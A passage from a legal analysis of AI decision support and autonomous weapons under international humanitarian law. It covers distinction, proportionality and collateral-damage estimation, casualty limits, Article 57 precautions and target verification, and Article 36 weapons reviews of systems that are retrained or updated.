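Article 36 objects that the pattern so far has been more attacks with "scant human evaluation", and that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians actually suffer. Greater accuracy in each strike doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes overall. If a force halves its error rate but strikes three times as many targets, it will hit 50 percent more people or objects by mistake.

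### Distinction at each of the six steps

The strike unit in the earlier example hunts rocket launchers, which are easy to classify legally because they are military objectives by nature. But they are mounted on trucks, and one covered by a tarpaulin may look like a farm truck.

At step 1, software flags possible launchers. This can make distinction easier, because analysts still judge every object and have more time for the doubtful ones. At step 2, analysts check a file that the software has compiled, and they may not notice if it leaves out a photograph of the truck carrying hay. Step 3 automates the estimate of civilian harm and has little effect on whether the target itself is lawful.

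Distinction first becomes clearly harder at step 4, when the commander approves targets in lists of forty. She may know roughly how many entries are wrong without having looked at those entries. The analysts' work on each file can still satisfy the law if it was thorough and is up to date.

At step 5, if the operator cannot tell in the minute he has whether he is looking at a launcher or a lorry, and does nothing, the strike goes ahead. This reverses the presumption that, in case of doubt, a lorry is civilian, unless the software holds fire when its confidence is too low. The brigade could avoid this by requiring the operator to confirm each target, which would return the unit to an earlier step.

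At step 6 the commander has to be satisfied beforehand that everything matching the profile will be a launcher. She might manage this on an empty plain, but the district has farms and villages. If she later widens the profile to include the trucks that supply the launchers, the system will be targeting objects that are lawful targets only because of how they are used. If she adds the launchers' crews, it will also have to recognise men who are trying to surrender.

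## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Even if every truck the strike unit hits really is a rocket launcher, an attack on one may be disproportionate because of the civilians nearby. The proportionality rule allows some expected harm to civilians, as long as it is not excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", but it sets no ratio between the two.

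The ICRC counts foreseeable indirect harm, however distant, as part of the expected harm. If a bomb cuts the power to a hospital, the patients who die a week later count too. The ICRC reads "concrete and direct" as limiting the advantage to gains that are substantial and fairly close. The rockets that a launcher will no longer fire would count, but a hope that its loss will discourage the enemy would not. The Protocol does not define "excessive".

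A commander has to estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage of an attack, then compare them. She can express the harm in deaths, injuries and wrecked houses, and the advantage in rockets not fired, ground gained or soldiers saved, but she has no common unit for comparing the two.

### Estimating the harm

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 edition of the American rules on estimating collateral damage replaced a 2007 manual. The 2015 edition, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, describes five levels of analysis. A classified version has since replaced that edition.

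At the first level, an analyst draws a zone around the target, wide enough to contain the effects of almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. If the zone contains no civilians or civilian objects, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can usually stop. Otherwise the analyst narrows the zone by choosing a type of weapon, then a particular warhead and fuse, and then a bomb that explodes underground or inside the target building. The analyst estimates civilian deaths and injuries only at the fifth level, using tables of population density.

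A program can do most of this work, which consists of measuring distances and looking up values. The Pentagon has incorporated DCiDE, its older estimation program, into a more automated tool, according to Defense Daily, a trade newspaper. Better data could also help. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told the newspaper that his team had relied on old census figures. He later worked with an American university on using mobile phone data to show when people were in an area.

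The result is still only an estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned commanders not to treat the figures as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". The method assumes that weapons work as designed. It leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody can predict and secondary explosions, such as those that wrecked the neighbourhood at Hawija. It also assumes that staff have identified the target correctly. The Joint Chiefs noted that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, and in those cases the estimate would be unreliable even if staff calculated the blast perfectly.

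Estimates of civilian harm can be badly wrong, as an American strike in Mosul in March 2017 showed. The bomb targeted two snipers on the second floor of a building, but it set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented drones from filming the building for two days. The officer who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside, and the American investigator concluded that the officer would have refused if he had known. Defense Daily reports that the information available before the strike conflicted on whether the risk to civilians was high.

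Armed forces could correct some of these errors by comparing their estimates with what happened. A study for the Joint Staff recommended this in 2010, as did a follow-up in 2018, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data*. The Pentagon replied that isolating the effect of one tool is generally impractical because so many factors affect civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who worked on both studies, disagreed, pointing to differences between predicted and actual harm. Garlasco said that the comparison was never made because American forces had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. Machine learning would make this omission more serious, because a program trained on old estimates instead of actual outcomes would reproduce the errors in those estimates.

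A single figure can also hide a small chance of very many deaths. An attack that is certain to kill three civilians and an attack with a 3 percent chance of killing 100 both have an average of three deaths. The Protocol does not specify how a commander should treat an unlikely catastrophe, but she cannot consider it if the software shows her only the average.

Commanders may also give too much weight to the first figure they see, which Dorsey calls anchoring. If software predicts two deaths and an analyst then reports a family arriving, the commander may raise her estimate to three or four when she should make a new estimate from scratch.

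### Estimating the advantage

Software can already rank targets by importance, as Maven reportedly did in the war with Iran. It could also use simulations to predict how long the enemy would need to repair a bridge, or how many supply trucks would have to take another road. Staff could use such forecasts to test a claim that destroying the bridge would stop an offensive.

However, a ranking does not estimate military advantage. The ICRC notes that the advantage from destroying identical objects changes with the wider military situation. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage the night before an armoured brigade crosses it and very little the next morning. A program would need information about the commander's plan, and much of the enemy's, to distinguish these cases.

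Forecasts of advantage are also harder to check than forecasts of harm. Investigators can in principle count the dead, but they cannot observe what the enemy would have done with a bridge if it had not been destroyed, so a program would have few reliable results to learn from. If staff record every destroyed target as a success, the program will learn to give high scores to destruction even when it does not help the campaign.

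### Comparing harm with advantage

Many lawyers accept software that estimates civilian harm and military advantage but think it cannot weigh one against the other. In a 2023 article summarised by the Asser Institute (2023), Taylor Woodcock, a researcher in international law, concludes that decision support systems currently lack the capacity for the contextual, qualitative and value-laden judgement that proportionality requires. Such systems find correlations in past cases. If earlier commanders usually approved strikes at night because the streets were empty, a program might treat darkness itself as a reason for approval. A program that avoided this mistake would still have to put a value on civilian lives.

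Dorsey adds that the assessment is meant to be difficult, which she bases on conversations with senior military lawyers. On this view, software that makes it feel easy removes part of what the law requires of the commander.

There is a serious case for calculating at least some of it. If two attacks offer the same advantage and one would kill five civilians and the other ten, no common unit is needed to prefer the first. A program could search thousands of combinations of weapon, angle and time for the least harmful option. Supporters can also argue that commanders already trade lives against advantage whenever they approve a strike, and that a formula would make these trades consistent and open to inspection. In its simplest form, an attack would pass if

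H ≤ k × A

where H is the expected harm, A is the anticipated advantage and k is the amount of harm that is acceptable for each unit of advantage.

It is hard to determine k, the largest number of expected civilian deaths a commander would accept per unit of military advantage. Suppose a commander has accepted three expected deaths to destroy a launcher and has refused twelve. If a launcher counts as one unit of advantage, k is somewhere between three and twelve, but her decisions don't show whether she would accept seven. Launchers also differ in military value, since one may be about to fire on a town and another may have broken down. Engineers could train a program on the decisions of hundreds of officers, but k would then reflect those officers' values, and the program would apply it to cases they had never seen.

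Schmitt and Thurnher suggest a more modest approach, in which commanders set a conservative limit on the collateral damage an autonomous weapon may cause and adjust it as needed. This is easier to defend because reasonable commanders can disagree about borderline cases, and a cautious limit avoids most of them. Letting a program block attacks is also safer than letting it approve them, because a wrong approval may lead to an unlawful attack, while a wrong refusal may mean a missed military opportunity.

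### Casualty limits fixed beforehand

American forces used such limits for years, though for people rather than machines. The "non-combatant casualty cutoff value" was the number of civilian casualties an operation could cause without approval from senior leaders, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*.

Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer, told Defense Daily that the idea of setting numerical limits on civilian deaths came from a missed opportunity on the first day of the war in Afghanistan in 2001. A drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were bodyguards. Central Command then held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that commanders could answer lawyers who objected. The limit for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30. Later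 limits varied with the target. Gersten gave 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

A single limit for all targets is a poor substitute for the legal test, as a rule of "up to five civilian deaths" illustrates.

**Invented example: a limit of five civilian deaths compared with the legal test**

| Target | Expected civilian deaths | Within the limit? | Likely legal answer |
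|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition depot supplying an offensive | 4 | Yes | Proportionate |
| Ammunition depot supplying an offensive | 8 | No | Possibly proportionate |
| One low-ranking fighter at home | 4 | Yes | Probably excessive |
| One low-ranking fighter at home | 8 | No | Excessive |

The rule treats the depot and the fighter alike, although the military advantage of attacking each is very different. It would allow the attack that kills four people to target one low-ranking fighter, and hold back a possibly lawful attack on the depot.

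A limit on expected civilian casualties is lawful as a ceiling if somebody still judges every attack below it and refers attacks above it to a more senior officer. The American limit worked this way on paper, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff told staff to ask both whether the harm would be excessive and whether a higher command had to decide. A ceiling can also be stricter than the law. The limit was zero for most targets in the war against Islamic State until the United States loosened it in 2016 (Military Times, *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS*, 2016). An official report found that a strike in Hatra, Iraq, had exceeded the limit of zero, but this alone did not make the strike unlawful.

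The limit replaces the legal judgement once staff treat any number of civilian deaths below it as permission to strike. Dorsey warns that fixed limits push commanders towards this, and cites an Israeli officer's account of a limit of 20 civilian deaths for each Hamas fighter. Gersten's account of the conference suggests that American limits were partly meant to work this way. A commander with a limit of six who saw four people beside the target could tell the lawyers that no further judgement was needed.

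Referring a strike to a senior officer is also a weak check if that officer always agrees. Gersten said that he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, and that Austin always told him to do what he thought best. Gersten still had to judge proportionality himself, as the law requires, but the calls added no independent review.

The Pentagon dropped the limits in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. Some advocates for protecting civilians regretted this. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said the limits forced commanders to discuss civilian casualties, and Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to less harm. Both were speaking about limits that people applied, and the risk is greater if a system fires whenever its own estimate is five or lower, because nobody then considers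 what the particular target is worth.

A commander could lawfully set a limit of five civilian deaths only if she had judged that number acceptable for the least valuable target the system might strike. If the system's target profile covers both a loaded launcher and an empty one, she has to base the limit on the empty one. For many profiles the only defensible limit would be zero, and even that protects only the civilians the software can detect.

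### One strike or the attack as a whole

Destroying ten radars may open a route for an air force, even if destroying only one may achieve almost nothing when its neighbours cover the gap. Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have therefore said that commanders should assess military advantage for the attack "as a whole" and not only for its separate parts. The ICRC lists these states and notes that the US Law of War Manual takes the same position.

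Suppose each of ten strikes on radars is expected to kill two civilians. A commander who judged each strike alone might find two deaths excessive and reject all ten. If she judges them together, she weighs 20 deaths against a route through the enemy's air defences, and may reasonably go ahead. She cannot fairly count the advantage of all ten strikes but the harm of only one.

"The whole" can be stretched to include the entire war, and almost any civilian harm looks small beside victory. The ICRC calls the issue a long-standing controversy and accepts the wider view only if the attack is a finite event and the strikes are related, for example because together they are meant to destroy a single composite objective such as an air-defence system. If the strikes are unrelated, the commander must assess the advantage of each one separately.

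This matters for software that produces long lists of targets. Strikes on forty launchers scattered across a district do not become one attack because a program put the launchers on the same list or a commander approved the strikes in the same hour. Lawyers disagree about whether one activation of an autonomous weapon counts as one attack. Even if it does, a commander should not use the most valuable target the weapon might hit to justify harm around the least valuable one.

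### Two hundred proportionate strikes

Suppose a force carries out 200 unrelated strikes in a month. Each is expected to kill three civilians, and in each case a commander reasonably judges that three deaths are not excessive. The expected total is 600 deaths. If each strike is a separate attack, the proportionality test applies to the three deaths expected from each strike, not to the total.

This was already possible when people did all the work. But if the force previously had only enough analysts for 20 strikes a month, the expected total was 60. Software can increase that total tenfold without any commander becoming more permissive.

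Earlier harm can still affect later assessments. If the first 150 strikes have closed two of a town's three clinics, the foreseeable consequences of damaging the last one are much worse. The military advantage may also shrink as the enemy loses launchers and crews. A commander who reuses the first day's assessment at the end of the month may approve a strike that has become disproportionate.

The total can also expose an error that is invisible in a single strike. If the software predicts three deaths per strike but the true average is five, 200 strikes will kill about 1,000 people, 400 more than predicted. Separate analysts would probably make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out, but one program can repeat the same mistake 200 times. If the force counts the dead and finds that the average is five, its commanders can no longer reasonably expect three and must start their next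 assessments from the higher figure.

Outside the proportionality test, the most relevant rule is the duty in Article 57 to take constant care to spare civilians. It applies to the conduct of military operations, not just to single attacks, so there is a good argument that a commander must pay attention to mounting civilian deaths and consider fighting differently. But the duty doesn't specify how many deaths are too many. It would be hard to show that a commander whose strikes killed 600 civilians had breached it if every strike had been carefully planned and judged.

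### Estimates that go out of date

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe collateral damage estimates as "perishable". A street that is empty at dawn may hold a market by nine. The estimate of military advantage can also become outdated, and this is harder to see. If the enemy calls off an offensive at eight, its ammunition depot looks the same on camera as it did at seven, but destroying it achieves less.

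If there is a 10 percent chance each hour that something changes enough to alter the commander's judgement, the chance that her assessment still holds is 81 percent after two hours (0.9 × 0.9) and about 53 percent after six. The real hourly chance would be much lower in an empty desert and higher in a city.

When a person chooses the target, staff can update the estimate of civilian harm shortly before the strike. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* describes using a second drone to watch the surroundings while the first one guides the weapon. With an autonomous weapon, the commander's assessment at activation must remain valid until the last possible strike, which the ICRC considers particularly difficult to ensure in cities. For the munition circling over the town, she would have to assume that it will strike the least important truck it might find on the busiest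 street it might reach within two hours.

Software could keep part of the assessment current. A munition with a good camera might count the people near a truck and hold fire if there were too many. A commander who learned in time that the attack had become disproportionate would have to cancel it. But the camera would not show whether destroying the truck still offered a military advantage. For that, the munition would need up-to-date information about the rest of the battle, which it could not receive if the enemy had jammed its link.

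## Precautions before and during an attack

The duty to cancel an attack that has become disproportionate is one of the precautions in Article 57 of the Protocol. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, notes that an attacker must take these precautions even when the expected harm would not be excessive. Suppose a commander expects a strike to kill three civilians, which would not be excessive. If a different fuse would save two of them without any military disadvantage, she must use it.

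When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Sari finds that most states now reject that limit. The British military manual extends the duties to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative", if they have some discretion over the attack. A speaker at an International Institute of Humanitarian Law round table (IIHL, 2021) similarly said that the duties fall on those with the authority and practical ability to take precautions.

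### What "feasible" means

Article 57 requires most precautions only as far as they are feasible. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. ICRC (2021) describes the wording as a balance "struck by pragmatism and consensus".

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) treats a precaution as feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, which may include delay, extra staff, danger to troops and targets that escape. Suppose a slower calculation would halve a program's mistakes in a list of 1,000 targets. If 200 of the targets are wrong, the calculation prevents 100 mistakes, but if only 10 are wrong, it prevents five. The slower calculation might be feasible in the first case but not in the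 second.

Even if a check is not feasible, the attack may still be unlawful because, as Wolf points out, it must meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality. A lack of time to check can therefore be a reason not to strike.

### The duties one by one

**What people and machines can do under Article 57**

| Duty | What a person does | What a machine can do | Loss if nobody watches after activation |
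|---|---|---|---|
| Constant care | Runs the whole operation so as to spare civilians | Track where civilians are and record reported harm | Nobody notices mounting harm and changes the plan |
| Verification | Checks that each target is a military objective | Collect sensor data and compare them with a target profile | Nobody catches a false match |
| Choice of means and methods | Picks the weapon, time and place that endanger civilians least | Compare many combinations quickly | Nobody adapts the choice to the target the weapon finds |
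| Refraining from unlawful attacks | Decides not to attack if the harm would be excessive | Estimate harm and hold fire when it detects people | Nobody weighs the harm around the actual target |
| Cancelling or suspending | Stops the attack if new facts make it unlawful | Break off when a signal disappears or people appear | Nobody learns of changes that the sensors cannot detect |
| Warning | Warns civilians if circumstances permit, and checks whether they have left | Send messages and count people leaving | Nobody sees that a warning has failed |
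| Choice between similar targets | Picks the one whose attack endangers civilians least | Rank targets by expected harm | Nobody corrects a bad ranking |

The choice of methods includes when and where to strike. Wolf notes that attacking men marked as targets in their homes, as Israeli officers reportedly did with the help of the Where's Daddy? system, would appear to maximise the harm to others. If officers could have struck a man alone on a road with little military disadvantage, Article 57 would have required them to do so.

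The duty to cancel or suspend arises only when it "becomes apparent" that an attack would be unlawful. Read literally, it would demand less of a force that doesn't monitor its attacks, because nobody would see that anything was wrong. The ICRC avoids this result by requiring attackers to keep collecting information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It wants autonomous weapons to let the user monitor events and switch the weapon off in time. Weapons that don't allow this should be able to destroy or neutralise themselves, with a backup that deactivates them. A munition that shuts down after two hours can still hit the wrong truck before then, and the ICRC doesn't think such features fulfil the duty by themselves.

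Attackers have difficulty warning civilians when nobody knows what a weapon will strike. Before a missile attack on a particular house, staff can telephone the residents and watch them leave. But if a munition will search a town for trucks, the commander can warn only the whole town, and its people cannot keep away from every truck. The ICRC says that if another feasible weapon would make an effective warning possible, the attacker may have to use that weapon.

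### The four parts of verification

The duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target comes without a list of steps. Sari divides the work into four parts, which the strike unit's search for rocket launchers can illustrate:

1. Gathering information. A drone films a truck with something long under a tarpaulin.
2. Assessing its reliability. An analyst asks how old and how clear the film is, and whether another source agrees. Denmark's military manual asks for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another.
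3. Legal characterisation. Staff conclude that the object is a rocket launcher, and that a launcher is a military objective.
4. Fixing the individual target. Just before firing, the crew confirms that the truck in their sights is the one in the film, and not a farm truck that has since parked beside it.

In NATO's targeting process, different people do these parts at different times. Staff make the formal legal characterisation from a file, sometimes weeks before the strike. The crew identifies the individual target immediately before firing, which NATO calls positive identification. Sari argues that verification is complete only after this step. The Danish and Norwegian manuals explicitly require staff to keep reassessing a target until the attack, even after it is on an approved list. The school in Minab reportedly remained on a target list years after a fence had separated it from the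 military compound.

As the strike unit automates, software takes over these parts at different steps. By step 2, it gathers much of the information and assembles the file. At step 4, for most of the forty files, the commander relies on whatever checks others have made. At step 6, the system assesses its own sensor data and fixes each individual target. People still do the legal characterisation, but only for launchers in general.

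### Whether people can finish verification before activation

Sari objects to treating activation as the decisive moment. The objection rests on the fourth part of verification, because Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked". Before launching the radar-hunting Harpy, staff can decide which hostile radars are lawful targets and how close a match must be, but nobody can identify the individual target until the weapon has found a radar. So a person or the weapon must complete verification after launch.

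The ICRC wants people to assess every possible strike before a weapon is activated, but also says that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions. These two statements are compatible only if someone supervises the weapon, or if the limits on its use make surprises very unlikely. The ICRC calls for both supervision and strict limits.

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis, not human judgement, and that machines may in future carry out this analysis as well as people or better. Sari, more cautiously, holds that people must take part where it is feasible and they can verify a target with more confidence than a machine. A machine could do all four parts only if it is reliable enough and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely harm to civilians. This might be the case if waiting for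 a human check would destroy most of the military advantage.

Sari's reading fits the text better than the ICRC's, because a person can know that launchers are military objectives without knowing what is under a particular tarpaulin. But a match between an object and the weapon's target profile is not automatically adequate verification. "Everything feasible" also includes steps staff could have taken beforehand, such as testing the profile on the district's farm trucks.

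If the weapon selects its target after activation, people cannot finish some other precautions beforehand either. The harm, the military advantage and the best choice of warhead all depend on which launcher the weapon finds and where. Sari describes three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, which takes time and a working link. It can weigh the harm against the advantage itself, which current systems are not sophisticated enough to do. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. This last option requires the least sophisticated technology, but in a farming district most launchers will be near a barn, a fence or a crop, so the weapon would seldom fire.

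### Fewer false positives at each stage of decision support

With decision support, a person approves each target, but mistakes can occur long before that. Wolf looks for ways to reduce false positives (civilians or civilian objects wrongly marked as targets) at three main stages.

**Legal qualification.** Staff decide which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets. They currently seem to do this without AI, so the precautions are the usual ones, such as checking the facts and the law carefully. If staff define a class too broadly, for instance as everyone an armed group pays, even software that works perfectly will list the group's clerks as targets.

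The force first chooses a method for deciding who belongs to the class. If analysts working by hand would make fewer mistakes than analysts using software, choosing the slower manual method is a possible precaution. Wolf sees no inherent reason why software should be less accurate.

The force then chooses the features by which it will recognise targets. A feature may be the legal reason for the attack, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, or a proxy that only tends to accompany that reason. A soldier's uniform is a strong proxy in many wars. Lavender reportedly used weaker ones, such as frequent changes of telephone or address, but families who flee bombing also change address often. Wolf's first precaution is therefore to measure the false positive rate of the chosen features. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much any further precaution would help.

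The force must also decide how closely a person has to match the proxies. In one of Wolf's examples, people who show every proxy are lawful targets 99 percent of the time, but only half of the real targets show every proxy. If there are 1,000 fighters, a strict cut-off finds 500 of them and wrongly lists about five civilians. Suppose a looser cut-off finds 800 fighters and its list is 90 percent accurate, so that it includes about 89 civilians. The looser cut-off adds 300 fighters and 84 civilians, so civilians make up about 22 percent of the added names, compared with 10 percent of the whole list. The commander should judge the looser cut-off by the names it adds, because the average for the whole list understates the risk of adding them.

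Finally, a person reviews the result. Wolf doubts that a reviewer could retrace everything the software did in the time military operations usually allow. The reviewer could instead ask whether the target looks plausible, or check it against information the software has not used. Reviewers reportedly did the latter when they checked that Lavender's targets were male. A recent sighting of the target with a weapon would be far more informative, but would take longer to obtain.

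Staff must establish that the person now in a house is the one on the target list. During the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken the embassy for another building. Staff who locate a man by his phone can make a similar mistake if he has lent it to his brother. Possible precautions include confirming the man's identity by a second method or requiring a closer facial recognition match.

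Mistakes at this stage add to earlier ones. If 90 percent of the names are right and the software finds the right person 90 percent of the time, only about 81 percent of its alerts will lead to a real fighter. The 10 percent error rate that officers reported for Lavender covered only the names.

### When a force makes its own checks impracticable

At first, the strike unit's twelve staff work eight-hour shifts and handle twelve targets a day, which allows eight hours of staff time per target. The software works well, so the brigade moves eight people to other jobs and raises the pace to 120 targets a day. The remaining four have 16 minutes of staff time per target. They stop watching the previous day's video of each site, which takes two hours and often shows where families are sheltering. A strike then kills a family that the video would have revealed. The brigade says that the check was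 not feasible. Dorsey and Bo warn more generally that speed can distort human oversight of decision support.

The brigade can rely on the usual definition of "feasible", which refers to the circumstances at the time. New Zealand's manual, which Sari cites, tells commanders to consider what reconnaissance and intelligence resources are available. This commander has four analysts. Somebody else may have moved the other eight, and they may be doing work elsewhere that saves soldiers or civilians. Article 57 also sets no minimum number of analysts, and small, poor armies have to be able to comply with it.

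However, the commander still has a choice on the day. Her four people can work 32 hours in total, enough for the full video check on 16 targets. The check is impracticable only if she insists on striking all 120, so she needs a reason to strike the other 104 without it. Waiting may lead to more deaths than the check would prevent if those launchers are shelling a town, but it is difficult to see why she cannot wait if they are broken down in a field and will still be there next week.

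The earlier decision to cut staff is also open to challenge, because the duty of constant care is not limited to single attacks and can cover decisions about staffing and pace. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal's prosecutor said that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence, a statement that Wolf and Sari both rely on. This requirement would mean little if a commander could set up the system and then weaken it as soon as it slowed the strikes.

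The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon, even if the autonomous weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene. Although the ICRC was not writing about staff cuts, its reasoning applies to them too. Otherwise an attacker could choose a method that rules out a precaution and then use that choice as an excuse.

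A force should not be able to rely on a limit that it chose freely and could still reverse. That may change if enemy fire killed the analysts, or if the brigade had good evidence, when it moved them, that the software would catch the same mistakes. The eight people's current work also matters, because under Wolf's comparison, bringing them back is a much greater military disadvantage if they are running the brigade's air defences than if they are preparing briefing slides.

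Gradual change makes the limit harder to challenge because there may be no single decision to examine. Fifteen changes that each cut the time per target by a fifth would reduce eight hours to about 17 minutes. An officer who compares each arrangement with the previous one sees a modest loss each time. She would notice that a whole type of check had disappeared only if she compared the latest arrangement with the original unit.

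### Whether a force must use its most accurate system

The duty to choose means of attack that spare civilians can also require a force to use more technology. If two systems are ready and neither would put the force at a greater military disadvantage, a commander would struggle to justify using the one that makes more mistakes. The committee on the Yugoslavia bombing said that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. Sari cites the lawyer William Boothby's view that a force should send a crewed mission if the crew could verify the target and an autonomous system could not. By the same logic, a force should use software if the software would verify the target better than an exhausted analyst.

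If senior officials bypassed the Pentagon's alerts about old intelligence in the Minab strike, as CNN's sources said, a way to check the intelligence already existed. The officials would then need to show that using it would have caused a serious military disadvantage.

A force need not use its best system every time, since it may have only a few and reasonably save them for fighting in a city. "More accurate" can also mean several things. A missile that lands within a metre of its aim point does not help if staff have chosen the wrong house, and software that did well in desert tests may do badly among farms. The ICRC says attackers may have to prefer an autonomous weapon that people can quickly deactivate over one they cannot. A slightly less accurate weapon may therefore be the better choice if an operator can quickly deactivate it.

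A duty to use accurate software does not require replacing people with it. Suppose human reviewers catch 90 of every 100 wrong targets, and a program also catches 90. If their mistakes are unrelated, using both would catch 99. The gain will be smaller in practice because an outdated photograph can cause both to miss the same wrong target, but using both may still be better than using either alone.

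A duty to buy better technology is harder to establish, since Article 57 applies to those who plan or decide upon attacks, not those who set defence budgets. Sari cites the legal scholar Kimberley Trapp, who argues that states must develop the information-gathering capabilities needed for verification, in proportion to their resources. Even without such a duty, better equipment makes more precautions feasible, so a check that the strike unit could not have made in its first year may be compulsory by its third.

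## Legal review of systems that change by small steps

Article 36 covers the officials who buy and update weapons, whom Article 57 mostly leaves out. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". States have this duty in peacetime as well as in war.

If no force could ever use the weapon lawfully, the state must keep it out of service. If its use would be unlawful only in some circumstances, the reviewer sets conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed in good weather, but much less well at high speed over rough ground. The reviewer could approve it with a checklist that restricts it to the conditions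 in which it works well. Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They apply all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

Article 36 does not specify who carries out the review. Some states have standing committees, but a single defence official may also do it. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought advice from a legal adviser at the right level of command could be enough without a formal review. Buchan doubts this would work for complex AI, because the adviser would have to understand how engineers trained and tested the system. Even the engineers cannot always explain its behaviour, so good test results may be "more luck than judgement".

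### Whom the duty binds

Article 36 binds the Protocol's parties, but few appear to comply. Buchan (2026) still relies on a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons. Even if all of them were parties, they would make up at most about one party in nine. The real number may be higher, since states usually keep their reviews secret.

This record weakens the argument that the duty is also customary law. Supporters can cite the Protocol's wide membership and a similar duty in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, an early treaty on explosive bullets. But the practice of states outside the Protocol carries particular weight, and Buchan names only two known to review weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is custom. Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to ensure it uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not say that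 custom requires them.

The ICRC also derives a duty to review from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states must respect IHL and ensure respect for it. Buchan accepts the argument but thinks the duty is narrower, requiring a state to review a weapon before fielding it, but not while studying or developing it, and only against IHL. Ukraine called legal review "an emerging standard of international law" at the Geneva talks in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

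The uncertainty matters for gradual automation because the best-documented decision support systems belong to the United States and Israel. Article 36 binds neither state, so each has considerable freedom to decide which changes to review.

### When a changed system is "new"

The Protocol does not define "new". Buchan counts a modified weapon as new if the change is material. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel is not a material change, but turning a program that defends a force's own computers into one that attacks the enemy's is.

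The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews, which Buchan quotes, covers existing weapons when a modification alters their function, and weapons that have passed a review and later changed. The British Ministry of Defence promises a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons to their whole life, including time in service. Buchan does not think the law requires continuous review, because only a material change makes an existing weapon new.

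These tests are easiest to apply to hardware. A battery that makes a drone slightly lighter changes little, but one that extends its flight time from one hour to six may invalidate an approval based on short flights. A software update can matter as much as a new warhead if it lets the drone propose its own targets.

Retraining is harder to classify. Retraining a launcher-recognition program on new video may leave its screen and official function unchanged but change which trucks it mistakes for launchers. The test results behind the original approval no longer describe the retrained program. In August 2026 the ICRC urged the Geneva Group to keep a requirement to test autonomous weapons in realistic and variable environments. If a force repeated such tests after each retraining, a reviewer would at least have evidence on whether the change was material.

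A system that keeps learning in use changes without any update for a reviewer to examine. Buchan warns that such a system may begin to behave unlawfully, and suggests strict conditions, such as using it only in stable surroundings or under direct human control. A simpler condition would be to switch off learning in the field, then test what the system has learned before releasing it as an ordinary update.

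A force can also put an unaltered system to a new use. British policy expressly covers this, but Article 36 requires a review only if the new use is a new "method" of warfare. Buchan limits methods to the structural use of a weapon, such as sending drones in swarms, and excludes particular tactics and procedures. If a force used a munition against radars over desert and now uses it against trucks over farmland, it is hard to say whether the method has changed or only the tactics or procedures. Either way, if the original reviewer approved the munition only for desert, the commander should go back to the reviewer.

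### Whether decision support needs a review

A weapon is generally something that can carry out an attack, so a program that lists names is not a weapon by itself. Buchan nevertheless treats Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? as means of warfare, using a definition that includes equipment with "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Programs that process information for targeting meet this definition, but programs that only map terrain or help a ship navigate do not. In Buchan's view, targeting programs meet it even when officers make the final decisions.

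By Buchan's account, the work of the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska implies that decision support can be a means of warfare, but she thinks it matters more that it is at least a method of warfare and therefore needs a review. Her approach focuses on how staff fight with the software, which may change even when the software does not.

The contrary view is that a target list injures nobody until a person acts on it. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 US Army regulation limited the term "weapon system" to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. Buchan's reading also faces a practical objection. The database that held the outdated record of the Minab school supplied information for targeting, as do many spreadsheets. If every such tool needed a review, the few lawyers who do this work would have little time for the dangerous ones.

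Buchan's reading fits the treaty better, because the words "means or method" would add little if only weapons counted. The objection about spreadsheets is a reason to read "direct impact" strictly, so that it covers a program that proposes whom to attack but not one that only stores what people type. A review could also help protect civilians. Buchan argues that reviewers of Where's Daddy? must warn commanders of the risk of excessive harm, require a careful damage estimate before each attack, and tell commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present.

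### Networks without a fixed shape

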